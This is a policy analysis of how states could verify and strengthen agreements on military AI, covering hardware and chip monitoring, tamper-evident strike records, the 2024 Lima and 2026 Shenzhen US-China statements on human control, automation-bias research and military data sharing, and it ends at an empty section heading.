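States can avoid having to inspect software by restricting hardware that inspectors can see. For states that fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning all small armed drones, whatever their software can do. Cold War negotiators did something similar when they banned whole classes of missile instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. Checking such a ban reveals few secrets and uses familiar methods, such as base inspections and observers at military exercises. A state could still cheat by keeping civilian drones and adding explosives later.

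The larger obstacle is that the ban would remove permitted weapons as well as the feared ones. Altmann counted around 40 countries with armed drones in 2024 and thought it was too late to persuade them to give the weapons up. Ukraine and Russia have both fielded more than a million drones.

### Controls on computing hardware

Chips are easier to find than code. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in buildings that have conspicuous cooling equipment and use a lot of power. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Smaller data centres start to look like other buildings.

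There are already large gaps in what is known about where AI chips are and who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which concentrated on big, visible sites and found the buildings that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could name the companies that own 15.7 million of the chips, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

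Locating a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that classifiers can tell AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. Meters on the chips would give better evidence, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take about four more years for enough chips to carry them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the chips' connections instead of modifying the chips, and concentrates on the link between a data centre and the outside world.

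These methods could reveal where a government's sensitive sites are and details of what it runs there. Some proposals add a remote off-switch, but countries that import their chips are unlikely to accept one from the countries that make them.

Monitoring chips, however, is poorly suited to most military AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they concede that narrow military applications may often need far less. A program that recognises tanks, for example, can escape every control of this kind. Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring computing power in military systems, where they hope it tracks danger more closely than in general ones, but they present this as a hypothesis to test. The tank program is a reason to doubt it. Counting chips also cannot show whether an officer approved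 a strike.

### Records that nobody can alter unseen

Gubrud and Altmann designed a method for exactly that problem. It gives up on proving what a weapon could do and checks afterwards what happened:

1. When an operator orders an attack, the control station records what the screen showed, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
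2. Software computes a hash from each recording. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original, and nobody can work backwards from it to the recording.
3. A sealed "glass box", whose design is public, stores the hash and the time. The station also sends its code to a second box on the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. An international body periodically collects the codes. The army keeps the recordings.
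5. Months later, the body asks for the recordings of a few attacks, which it picks at random or because something looked suspicious. It computes the hashes again, and a mismatch exposes tampering.

Unlike the codes, the recordings give away useful information, so Altmann would delay their release until they no longer affect the fighting, though probably for not much more than a year. In a long war that may be too soon, because year-old footage can still show an enemy how well the current cameras see.

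An army could cheat by not recording an event. Zhao stresses that hashes protect the entries in a log but cannot reveal a missing one, so a checker needs a second record from an independent source. In war the victim could supply one, since it knows when and where the strikes landed. If the attacker has no code for a strike that the victim has documented, that would suggest the attacker left it out of the log. The victim would still have to show whose drone it was, and it has a motive to invent strikes.

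An army could also keep accurate records of worthless approvals, because a log can prove that an officer pressed a button but not that the officer understood the target. The video helps a little, because an officer who approves forty targets in two minutes has plainly not studied them.

Armies already record their remote attacks, and hash functions are standard software, but the system as a whole is not mature. Eleven years after the first proposal, Altmann was still calling for simulations, a systematic study of ways to cheat, and rules for drones that destroy themselves on impact.

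### Reports from companies and insiders

People can reveal facts that sensors miss, as when an engineer knows that the approval step is a sham or that a second version of the software exists. Baker and colleagues compare six methods and find whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, since they need no new technology. Interviews with staff are nearly as simple and ready to use.

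A government can defeat both by telling only a few loyal people about a programme, which is easier with a small drone programme than with a large data centre. Whistleblowers may also expose more than the violation, so Baker and colleagues favour narrow, non-public reporting. I expect whistleblowing to work unevenly between rivals, because an engineer takes a much greater risk by reporting a government that jails its critics.

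Cloud providers also keep useful billing records, which show the type of chip and the hours each customer uses. But these records don't cover computers that an army runs itself. Ansari notes that rules in Europe and the United States have relied on companies' own figures without an independent technical check.

### What nuclear inspectors learned, and how slowly

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures and caught the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. These systems combine states' declarations of their nuclear material, inspectors' measurements of it, and intelligence agencies' tips about secret sites. For nuclear tests, a network of 300 stations picks up sound waves and airborne particles.

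Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first concentrated on the sites that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and that failure persuaded governments to give the inspectors much stronger powers. The United States and the Soviet Union also strengthened their checks on each other in stages. They relied on their own satellites and spies in 1972, accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and extended them to long-range missiles in a treaty signed in 1991. It took the two governments 19 years to get that far, even though the missiles were the size of a bus.

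Baker thinks the approach could carry over to the training of large AI models. Advanced chips, like uranium, are physical and countable, and he roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that on-site inspectors can often substitute for technology that is years away.

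The comparison is much weaker for software on a drone. Fujimoto and Benz see a closer parallel in biological weapons, which are banned without a system for verifying compliance. In that field, knowledge is widespread, private firms do much of the work, and the same equipment serves peaceful research.

AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University, argues that verification depends on "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", and that this moment has passed. That seems too strong, because Washington and Moscow did not trust each other much in 1972 but could still monitor each other by satellite without permission. Methods that work without the other side's help have the best prospects when relations are bad.

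### What one alarm is worth

All these methods miss some violations and raise some false alarms. Imagine that a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is violating an agreement. Its monitoring catches a violation half the time, and wrongly accuses a compliant rival 5 percent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
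| **Rival violates** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Rival complies** | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Of the 95 alarms, 50 are correct, so an alarm raises the chance of a violation from 10 percent to about 53 percent. A government that retaliated after every alarm would punish an innocent rival almost half the time. The absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a violation only to about 5.5 percent.

Whether a 53 percent chance of a violation justifies retaliation depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If W is the harm from punishing an innocent rival and M is the harm from ignoring a real violation, retaliation makes sense when the chance of a violation exceeds W/(W + M). A government that considers wrongful punishment three times as harmful as ignoring a violation should retaliate only if that chance exceeds 75 percent.

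It can reach that point with a second, independent check of the same quality. Another alarm would raise the chance to about 92 percent, while no alarm would lower it to 37 percent. The checks must really be independent, though, because two analysts reading the same satellite photograph tend to make the same mistake.

Waiting for two alarms also lowers the government's chance of catching a violation, from 50 to 25 percent a year if it runs both checks every year. In the repeated game with the payoffs used earlier, a rival with a discount factor of 0.8 complies if it gives a weight of at least one half to the points it will score after discovery. Leaving aside false alarms, that weight is 0.67 with a 50 percent chance of discovery each year, and exactly 0.5 with a 25 percent chance, which would only just give the rival a reason to comply.

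The sensible response to a single alarm is usually a question, a request for records or a small step that is easy to reverse. Retaliating immediately and permanently is worse because a false accusation can then end an agreement that both sides are keeping. If two compliant governments each face a 5 percent risk of a false accusation every year, their agreement has a 64 percent chance of ending this way within ten years.

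Interpreting an alarm depends as much on prior suspicion as on the equipment. After the same alarm, an official who had put the chance of a violation at 1 percent should raise it to 9 percent, while one who had put it at 30 percent should raise it to 81 percent. In practice, governments also have to guess the error rates. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate even for detecting AI training by its power use, one of the simpler methods.

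### Promises that need little checking

Some promises don't need inspectors because the other side can see compliance for itself, as with a promise to keep drones away from warships. A government that receives notice of a flight can compare the notice with the actual flight, and it can test a telephone line by calling it. These promises still need clear wording and a way to settle disputes.

Some promises hold because states gain little by breaking them. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays cannot detect, though none of them has compliance measures. This is partly true of a promise to test AI before fielding it, because a drone that mistakes its own side's trucks for the enemy's harms the state using it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose common testing standards that each government would apply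 with its own staff, without disclosing details of its weapons.

Self-interest gives an army reason to keep only part of such a promise. It has good reason to test whether its software hits the right truck, but much less reason to spend a month testing how it behaves near a foreign hospital. When care would reduce speed or firepower and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was taken, as with the review of target lists, a rival should give an unverified promise little weight in its military planning.

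## Promises to keep humans in military decisions

A promise of human control leaves a specified military decision to a person, but outsiders can hardly check whether an army keeps it. The presidents of the United States and China still made such a promise for nuclear weapons in 2024, and an American official says that in 2026 they agreed on something similar for other military decisions.

How much control a person has depends partly on how the machine works. An air-defence computer with a human "in the loop" detects an incoming missile but fires only if an officer tells it to. With a human "on the loop", it fires unless the officer stops it. With the human "out of the loop", the officer switches it on and cannot intervene afterwards. Control also requires time and information, so an officer in the loop who has two seconds to judge a red dot on a screen has little control.

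### The nuclear statement of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly declared in November 2024 that people should keep "control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", after meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Peru. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, this was the first time the two countries had agreed on the point, and China had until then resisted declaring it in public. The Biden administration had taken the same position a month earlier, in a national security memo that prohibited using AI to get around the procedures for launching nuclear weapons.

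The statement is fairly clear because it is narrow. It prohibits a computer from deciding to use a nuclear weapon, but still allows AI to do almost everything that leads up to the decision, such as reading the radar, judging whether an attack is under way and ranking the possible responses.

Those earlier steps can matter as much as the decision itself. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. Read literally, the Lima promise would allow a government to replace him with software as long as its leader made the final choice.

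Officials had little chance to settle such questions afterwards. The most recent US-Chinese talks on limiting nuclear arms took place in November 2023, a year before Lima (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). China declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. In November 2026 the two countries and Russia promised a new dialogue on nuclear risks, which could discuss AI's role in early warning, but they announced no steps or timetable.

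### What Washington and Beijing reported from Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026, again around an APEC summit. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him and mentions other safeguards without naming any.

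The Chinese account is much vaguer. In Xinhua's official summary of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control. His proposal is about AI in general, and the summary doesn't mention military decisions or an agreement about them.

The leaders published one joint text that day, with Vladimir Putin of Russia. The four points of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, but not AI. By early December, no official text of the understanding Bessent described had appeared, nor had any Chinese confirmation of it.

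Trump's remarks were vaguer than Bessent's. He said that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the two leaders did not define the minimum guardrails. On the same visit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

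A political commitment has to be public, and so far only the American government has announced this one, through Treasury Secretary Bessent. His account of the conversation may well be accurate, since Xi's public remark is compatible with it and official summaries leave out a great deal.

### "Involved", "autonomous" and "major"

Bessent described the understanding three times in one interview, and each version would bind an army differently:

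| Bessent's words | Decisions covered | What an army must do |
|---|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | All of them, down to ordering spare parts | Give a person some part in each decision |
| "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only | Stop software from carrying them out alone |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of a major operation | Give a person some part in starting it |

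("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.)

Being "involved" in a decision is much weaker than having control over it, which the Lima statement required. The officer who picks a target is involved in the strike, but so is one who glances at a screen, and arguably so is the engineer who set the software's thresholds a year earlier. Bessent also spoke of decisions that the AI "makes". If the software makes the decision, the person does not, and so lacks control in the strict sense.

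American policy has a fairly settled definition of an autonomous weapon, which is any weapon that picks and attacks targets by itself. China's 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons used a far narrower definition, in which one basic feature is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so Xi promised very little if he had this definition in mind.

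Nobody has defined what makes an action "major". The number of weapons, the expected deaths, the target and the risk of escalation would all be reasonable tests, but they lead to different answers. Using one drone to sink an empty patrol boat is a minor action by most measures, but the risk of escalation would make it major if the boat belonged to a nuclear power and the two countries were not yet at war.

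### Four hard cases

Suppose that both armies wanted to obey Bessent's words and asked their lawyers about four situations. The lawyers would probably reply along these lines:

| Situation | A human involved in any decision | No autonomy in major actions | A human involved at the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves 200 targets in an hour | Allowed, if a click counts | Allowed, if a click counts | Allowed |
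| A missile-defence system fires in automatic mode | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts | Allowed, if defence is not "major" | Probably not covered |
| A drone loses its radio link and attacks a new target | Forbidden, unless launching it counts | Allowed, if one drone is not "major" | Allowed |
| AI runs a cyber operation that a general ordered | Forbidden, unless the order counts | Depends on the damage | Allowed |

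The top row has the most worrying answers, because every version of the promise permits the practice. An officer who has one hour to approve 200 targets has 18 seconds for each. If one target in ten is wrong, the list contains 20 mistakes. If a proper check takes five minutes and catches half the mistakes, the officer can properly check only 12 targets in the hour. On average, those 12 include 1.2 mistakes, of which the officer catches 0.6, and the other 19.4 wrong strikes go ahead with human approval. Properly checking the whole list in an hour would take 17 officers, who would still miss ten mistakes on average.

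These numbers are plausible. In 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli intelligence officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant in Gaza, even though they knew the program was wrong in about a tenth of cases. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts examined each target independently.

Missile defence poses the opposite problem, because a strict rule would forbid automatic defences that nearly every navy considers essential. A missile flying just above the waves may leave a ship's crew less than a minute to react, so commanders switch the defences to automatic when they expect an attack, and the computer then fires at incoming missiles without further orders. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give this up. An honest agreement would exempt defence against incoming missiles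 and address the risk that the system mistakes an airliner for one, for example by requiring an officer to monitor the system and be able to stop it.

When a drone loses its link, it follows instructions set beforehand. It might fly home, carry on to the target its operator chose, or look for another target. Flying home raises no problem. A drone that carries on is following a human decision, though nobody can call it off if a bus pulls up beside the target. Only the search for a new target clearly takes the choice away from people. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons already draws the line there for drones that normally need an operator's approval, which shows that governments can write a usable rule. But the rule puts an army at a disadvantage, because its enemy has more reason to jam drones that give up when they lose contact. The word "major" is also a poor test here, because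 a thousand drones might each carry out a minor action.

It is hard to say when a cyber operation is "launched". A general might approve a campaign against an enemy's power grid in January. The software then breaks into computers for months, choosing which ones by itself, and shuts off the power in June. A person was involved in the January order, but perhaps not in anything that followed. It is also unclear whether planting the code was already a military action or just spying. The Pentagon's directive excludes cyber operations, so it doesn't address these questions.

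### Whether human approval is a real check

All of these rules assume that a person who must approve a machine's advice will catch some of its mistakes. The experimental evidence for this is mixed.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that warned them about problems and was usually right. When the computer failed to warn of a problem, the students who relied on it noticed the problem only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without a computer. When the computer recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it in about two thirds of cases. Psychologists call this tendency to rely too much on computers automation bias.

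A later experiment, described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), more closely resembled deciding on a strike. Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people images marked as enemies or civilians, then showed one again without its mark and asked whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds 58 percent of the time in one study and 67 percent in another, and their decisions got considerably worse.

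But trust in machines varies with experience of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Training therefore probably helps, but a short course could teach officers just enough to make them trust AI too much.

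None of these participants was an officer with lives at stake, and Holbrook's robot was much worse than any system an army would knowingly buy. Real crews can also make the opposite mistake and act against correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Humans were fully in control, and a machine would arguably have done better.

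Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and worsen them when the AI was better.

As software improves, accuracy will become a weaker argument for human approval, but other arguments remain. A court can try an officer but not a program. Also, a thousand copies of the same software can make the same mistake within a second, whereas a thousand officers would probably make different mistakes, and more slowly. Human approval has these benefits only if the officer has enough time and some evidence other than the machine's output. A promise that specified a minimum time for each target, or a second source of evidence, would be more useful than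 one that required a human to be "involved".

### Restraint that needed no bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the United States and China each kept humans in control of nuclear weapons because it thought this was a good idea for its own reasons, not because the other agreed to do the same. On their account, the two governments negotiated only when and in what setting to announce this in the Lima statement. If this is right, the statement was an example of parallel restraint, and Washington would have kept its policy even if Beijing had refused to sign up.

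The American half of the argument is well supported. The Pentagon had already promised to keep a human in the loop in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and the White House memo also came before Lima. Presidents also have an obvious motive, since a computer that could start a nuclear war would take away their most important power.

The claim about China rests more on inference, because China's nuclear command is secret. Xi, like Biden, presumably doesn't want to hand his authority to a program. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has some reason to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders if Moscow had been destroyed, but it left the final choice to a few officers in a bunker. The Soviets stopped short of full automation despite their fear of such an attack, which supports MacCarthy and Schonander,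 but they came closer to it than we would expect if restraint were easy.

They propose the Lima statement as a model for other understandings on AI. For Shenzhen, the model fits only part of the promise. Both armies surely want a person to decide whether to start a war. Neither has the same selfish reason to have a person check every target once a war has begun, because the faster side gains an advantage. Militaries already face the temptation to skip these checks. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the journalist Amber Wang noted in the South China Morning Post that militaries were using AI more and more, including in the American and Israeli war on Iran.

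In July, MacCarthy and Schonander also advised against seeking "red lines" until the two sides had rebuilt some trust. Four months later, Bessent announced an understanding that sounds like a red line. Either the two sides had rebuilt trust quickly, or the understanding was loose enough not to require it.

### What a promise can still change

Sceptics can fairly say that a promise to keep humans in military decisions is worthless if both sides already planned to do what it requires, and unenforceable if it requires more, because tamper-proof records of human decisions remain a proposal. Such a promise could still affect behaviour in three ways.

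One way a promise can take effect is through orders at home. Officers obey regulations rather than summit statements, so a promise matters more once a defence ministry turns it into rules for buying, testing and using weapons. The nuclear case is only weak evidence of this, because the American memo came before the Lima statement and so cannot have resulted from it. After Shenzhen, the clearest sign that a government meant its promise would be a revised Pentagon directive or a Chinese regulation that defined "major military actions", but neither has been made public.

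The promise could also change what each side expects of the other. Suppose each government would rather keep humans in control, but only if its rival does too. It scores 4 points if both keep humans in control and 2 if both automate. If only one automates, that side scores 3 and the other 0. Let p be the chance that the rival keeps humans in control. A government that keeps humans in control then scores 4p on average, while one that automates scores 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Keeping humans in control is the better choice when p is above two thirds. A statement that raised a worried government's estimate of p from 60 to 70 percent would change its decision, even without inspectors or penalties.

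The game theorist Robert Aumann identified a problem with such promises in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). A government that intends to automate also wants its rival to hold back, since that raises its own score from 2 to 3. It would make the same promise as a government that intends to hold back, so the promise alone should not persuade anyone. The promise becomes more convincing when it comes with something a cheating government would be reluctant to provide, such as published rules or a long explanation of how the launch procedure works.

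Finally, a public promise makes open reversal embarrassing. A president who announced that computers could now launch nuclear weapons would have to explain what had changed since Lima, and allies and voters would object. The risk of embarrassment protects the nuclear statement reasonably well, because two leaders made it in plain words. It does nothing to prevent secret cheating, and it barely protects the Shenzhen understanding, because China could deny having agreed to it and a later American government could say that an officer who approved 200 targets in an hour was "involved". Trump and Xi could make such evasions harder by putting the understanding in writing when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

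## Sharing information and data about military AI

A government's promise to keep humans in military decisions is more credible if it also publishes the orders that carry it out. Diplomats use the term "data sharing" both for publishing such orders and for more sensitive exchanges, such as Ukraine's decision in 2026 to let British weapons makers train AI on five million frames of combat video. A government could safely show its orders even to its enemies, but it would share combat video only with friendly countries.

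### Five kinds of sharing

People use the phrase for at least five practices:

| What a government shares | Who gains | What leaks | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and oversight rules | Rivals, who can better predict its forces | When its forces will hold back | Rivals and allies |
| Methods of testing and evaluation | Armies that test less well | Which conditions it thought worth testing | Rivals and allies |
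| Results on failures | Armies with similar systems, and civilians nearby | Weaknesses it has not repaired | Allies, and rivals for selected failures |
| Training or operational data | Armies with little combat experience | Its sensors, its tactics and the gaps in its data | Allies only |
| Standards for handling data | Armies that buy or combine data | Almost nothing | Rivals and allies |

Doctrine is the easiest information to share because much of it is already public, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research lab, suggests that a government could take the even smaller step of naming the officials who must approve a worrying capability, or just listing the capabilities that need their approval. Sharing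 rules can still help an adversary, for example by revealing that a navy's drones will return home if jammed.

States that endorsed the A Coruña text, REAIM (2026), encouraged each other to share their policies, oversight arrangements, and methods for assessing risk and checking that new weapons are legal. They also proposed joint seminars, table-top exercises and visits to facilities. Sharing legal review methods is probably the most useful of these measures, because a foreign government that knows which questions a ministry's lawyers ask can ask how they answered them for a particular weapon. But the measures are all voluntary, and neither superpower endorsed the text.

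Sharing test methods reveals a little more, because an enemy can look for conditions the tests left out. If an army describes trials in snow, dust and darkness but none in rain, the enemy has a reason to wait for rain before attacking. Still, Shoker and colleagues note that both sides usually want their systems to be safe, and that some researchers imagine allies and adversaries developing basic tests together.

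### A classifier that fails in haze

Suppose a navy installs software that uses camera images to label approaching aircraft as civilian or military. In clear weather it mislabels 2 in 1,000 civilian aircraft as military, but in haze it mislabels 80 in 1,000. It correctly labels 95 percent of military aircraft in both conditions.

That difference makes the software's alarms nearly worthless in haze. If 2,000 aircraft pass the ship and two of them are military, the software will raise about six alarms in clear weather and about 162 in haze. Only two will be correct in either case. An officer who doesn't know about the problem will take both kinds of alarm equally seriously, and may shoot down an airliner.

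The navy should obviously tell its own crews. It could also tell outsiders, in any of four ways:

| What the navy discloses | How it prevents accidents | How an enemy could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure: "Our software confuses aircraft in haze" | Other navies check their own software, and airliners keep away | It attacks in haze, when crews doubt their software |
| The test method: how to simulate haze and count mistakes | Other navies can find and measure the same fault | It learns which weather the navy tested |
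| The test data: images, correct labels and the software's answers | Other navies can confirm the result | It learns how good the cameras are, and can build an imitation of the software |
| The model itself | Outsiders can find faults that the navy missed | It can practise fooling the software in private |

Disclosing the failure does a lot of good if the navy describes it in general terms. An airline only needs to know that haze causes mistakes. It would gain little from learning that mistakes rise sharply when visibility drops below four kilometres and the sun is behind the aircraft, but an attacker could use those details to choose when to attack and from which direction.

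Of the four, the test method offers the best trade-off for sharing. A rival can use it to test its own software on its own images without telling anyone the result. The rival also doesn't have to trust the navy, because it can see for itself whether the test finds mistakes.

Sharing the test data is much more dangerous. Images from the navy's cameras reveal the cameras' range and resolution. If the navy also shares the software's outputs for those images, an engineer can train an imitation that makes similar mistakes, then use it to search for a paint scheme that would make the software mistake a bomber for an airliner. The navy could avoid most of this risk by building a separate test set from public photographs of airliners, adding artificial haze and leaving out its software's outputs. The test would be less realistic, but other navies could still run it.

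Handing over the navy's model would be reckless. An enemy could test many disguises against it at home, and the navy would learn which one worked only during an attack. Sharing the model would also add little safety, because a rival with different cameras and software needs to find the faults in its own system.

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, are more optimistic about sharing results. They propose a military AI data exchange, in which governments share what they learn from evaluations and from red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They argue that these results show a model's capabilities with less risk of revealing how its makers built it. The argument is good when applied to large language models, whose makers mainly want to protect their training methods. It is much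 weaker for the navy's classifier, because an enemy would rather know when the software fails than how the navy built it.

They also argue that disclosing a flaw makes it easier to believe a government that later blames the flaw for an accident. That could prevent a war, but a navy could also publish a long list of flaws and then blame one of them for a deliberate attack. The disclosure would be more convincing if the navy also announced what it had done about the flaw, such as forbidding crews to rely on the software in haze. A captain who fired in haze based only on the software would then be breaking a published order.

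Even friendly crews need to know what mistakes a system can make. When the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the commander of another American warship nearby had correctly judged the plane to be civilian, according to the 2023 workshop proceedings by Shoker and colleagues. He didn't share his opinion because he assumed that the *Vincennes*'s more advanced system was more reliable than his own judgment.

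### Whether safety methods help a rival fight

A military commander might object that sharing this information helps the enemy. Armies want reliable weapons largely because they are better at destroying targets. A rival that learns to test how its software performs in haze will fix the software, mistakenly fire fewer missiles at airliners, and have more left to fire at the commander's own aircraft.

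One reply in the workshop proceedings is that safety and performance are separate lines of research. For example, teaching a language model nuclear physics improves its performance, while training it to refuse requests for bomb designs improves its safety. AI companies often publish their safety work and keep the rest secret. But safety and performance can't be separated in a classifier that only labels aircraft, because both depend on how accurate the labels are.

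Some safety measures prevent accidents without making a weapon much more effective. For example, a rule that crews must try to reach an unidentified aircraft by radio before firing in haze protects airliners but doesn't help a rival find bombers. Training the weapon's software on thousands of hazy images would probably help with both. A navy could therefore share the rule with a rival and withhold the images.

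The admiral could also weigh the two risks directly. Let *a* be the reduction in the yearly chance of a mistaken attack that comes from sharing a method, and *A* the harm that such an attack would do. Let *w* be the yearly chance of war, and *L* the extra losses that the rival could inflict because it had the method. Sharing is worthwhile if

aA > wL

If sharing cuts the chance of a mistaken attack from 1 percent a year to half a percent, and the chance of war is 1 percent a year, sharing is worthwhile when the mistaken attack would do more than twice as much harm as the extra wartime losses. For an obvious idea such as testing in bad weather, those extra losses are tiny, because the rival would soon have thought of it anyway. The harm from a mistaken attack may be very large, because it could start the war.

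American officials seem to have reasoned this way in the early 1960s, when they publicly described the coded locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy the idea. They explained what the locks were for but not how to build or defeat them.

The admiral has a better case when unreliability is the only thing stopping a rival from deploying a weapon. A rival that doesn't trust its drone swarm will not send it to war. If a shared test method helped its engineers find the last serious fault, the rival could put thousands of new drones into service, and *L* would no longer be tiny.

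### What allies share with each other

Allies share more than rivals do, but less freely than one might expect. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveyed the United States' existing arrangements. The country had testing agreements with 11 others, including Australia, Britain, France and Germany. Under these agreements, one country can pay to use another's test sites, and the two can legally exchange test data. Testing abroad is also useful because software that works at home may fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

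For classified research, defence ministries can attach a Data Exchange Annex to a broader agreement on buying equipment. The annex specifies which technical data the two sides may exchange, often by listing weapon systems and their parts. A 1970 annex between the United States and Israel allowed them to exchange information about ways of developing software. Stanley-Lockman suggests that allies start with such subjects and share sensor recordings later.

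The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are the English-speaking allies that share the most intelligence. They shared data for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video. In a 2018 exercise in Australia, they tested joint software meant to let one operator control 17 uncrewed vehicles.

Stanley-Lockman warned that even close allies may hesitate to share test data if it reveals the weaknesses of their systems. Defence contractors also own much of the data, so two governments can agree to an exchange that they have no right to carry out. The American testing agreements also did not cover Japan or South Korea.

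Technical methods can reduce how much data countries need to share. In federated learning, each country trains a shared model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model. Stanley-Lockman cites an estimate that this takes about ten times as much computing as training on one combined dataset. Countries can also share synthetic data, which imitate the structure of real recordings without revealing them but may miss the details that cause failures in the field.

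Ukraine has chosen a simpler arrangement, in which allies use its data without taking it away. In March 2026 its defence minister announced a platform for training drone software on millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). The images include tanks, artillery, infantry and drones (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). Britain became the first foreign partner in August. Up to 12 British companies can train models inside the protected system (Mukhina, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, 2026).

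British firms get pictures that no peacetime exercise can provide, and Ukraine gets better software for its war. Its defence ministry says that systems trained on the data already help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time.

Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, explain that keeping the videos gives allies a reason to stay on good terms with Ukraine, because they must come back for access. An ally that had copied everything could walk away. New footage arrives every day and old footage loses value as the fighting changes, so the loss from walking away grows over time.

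The arrangement gives more control over the videos than over the models trained on them, which have to leave the protected system to run on British drones. If Russia recovered a working model from a wrecked drone, its engineers could practise fooling it, just as an enemy could with the navy's classifier.

Ukraine could hardly offer this to a rival, since the point is to build better weapons. A rival would also have reason to refuse, because whoever supplies training images can add false labels that teach the recipient's software to overlook a certain vehicle. Stanley-Lockman notes that testers may struggle to detect this "data poisoning" because the damage happens before testing starts. The 2023 workshop proceedings add that access to data may be only a weak incentive for the United States and China, because both already have so much.

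### Rules for handling military data

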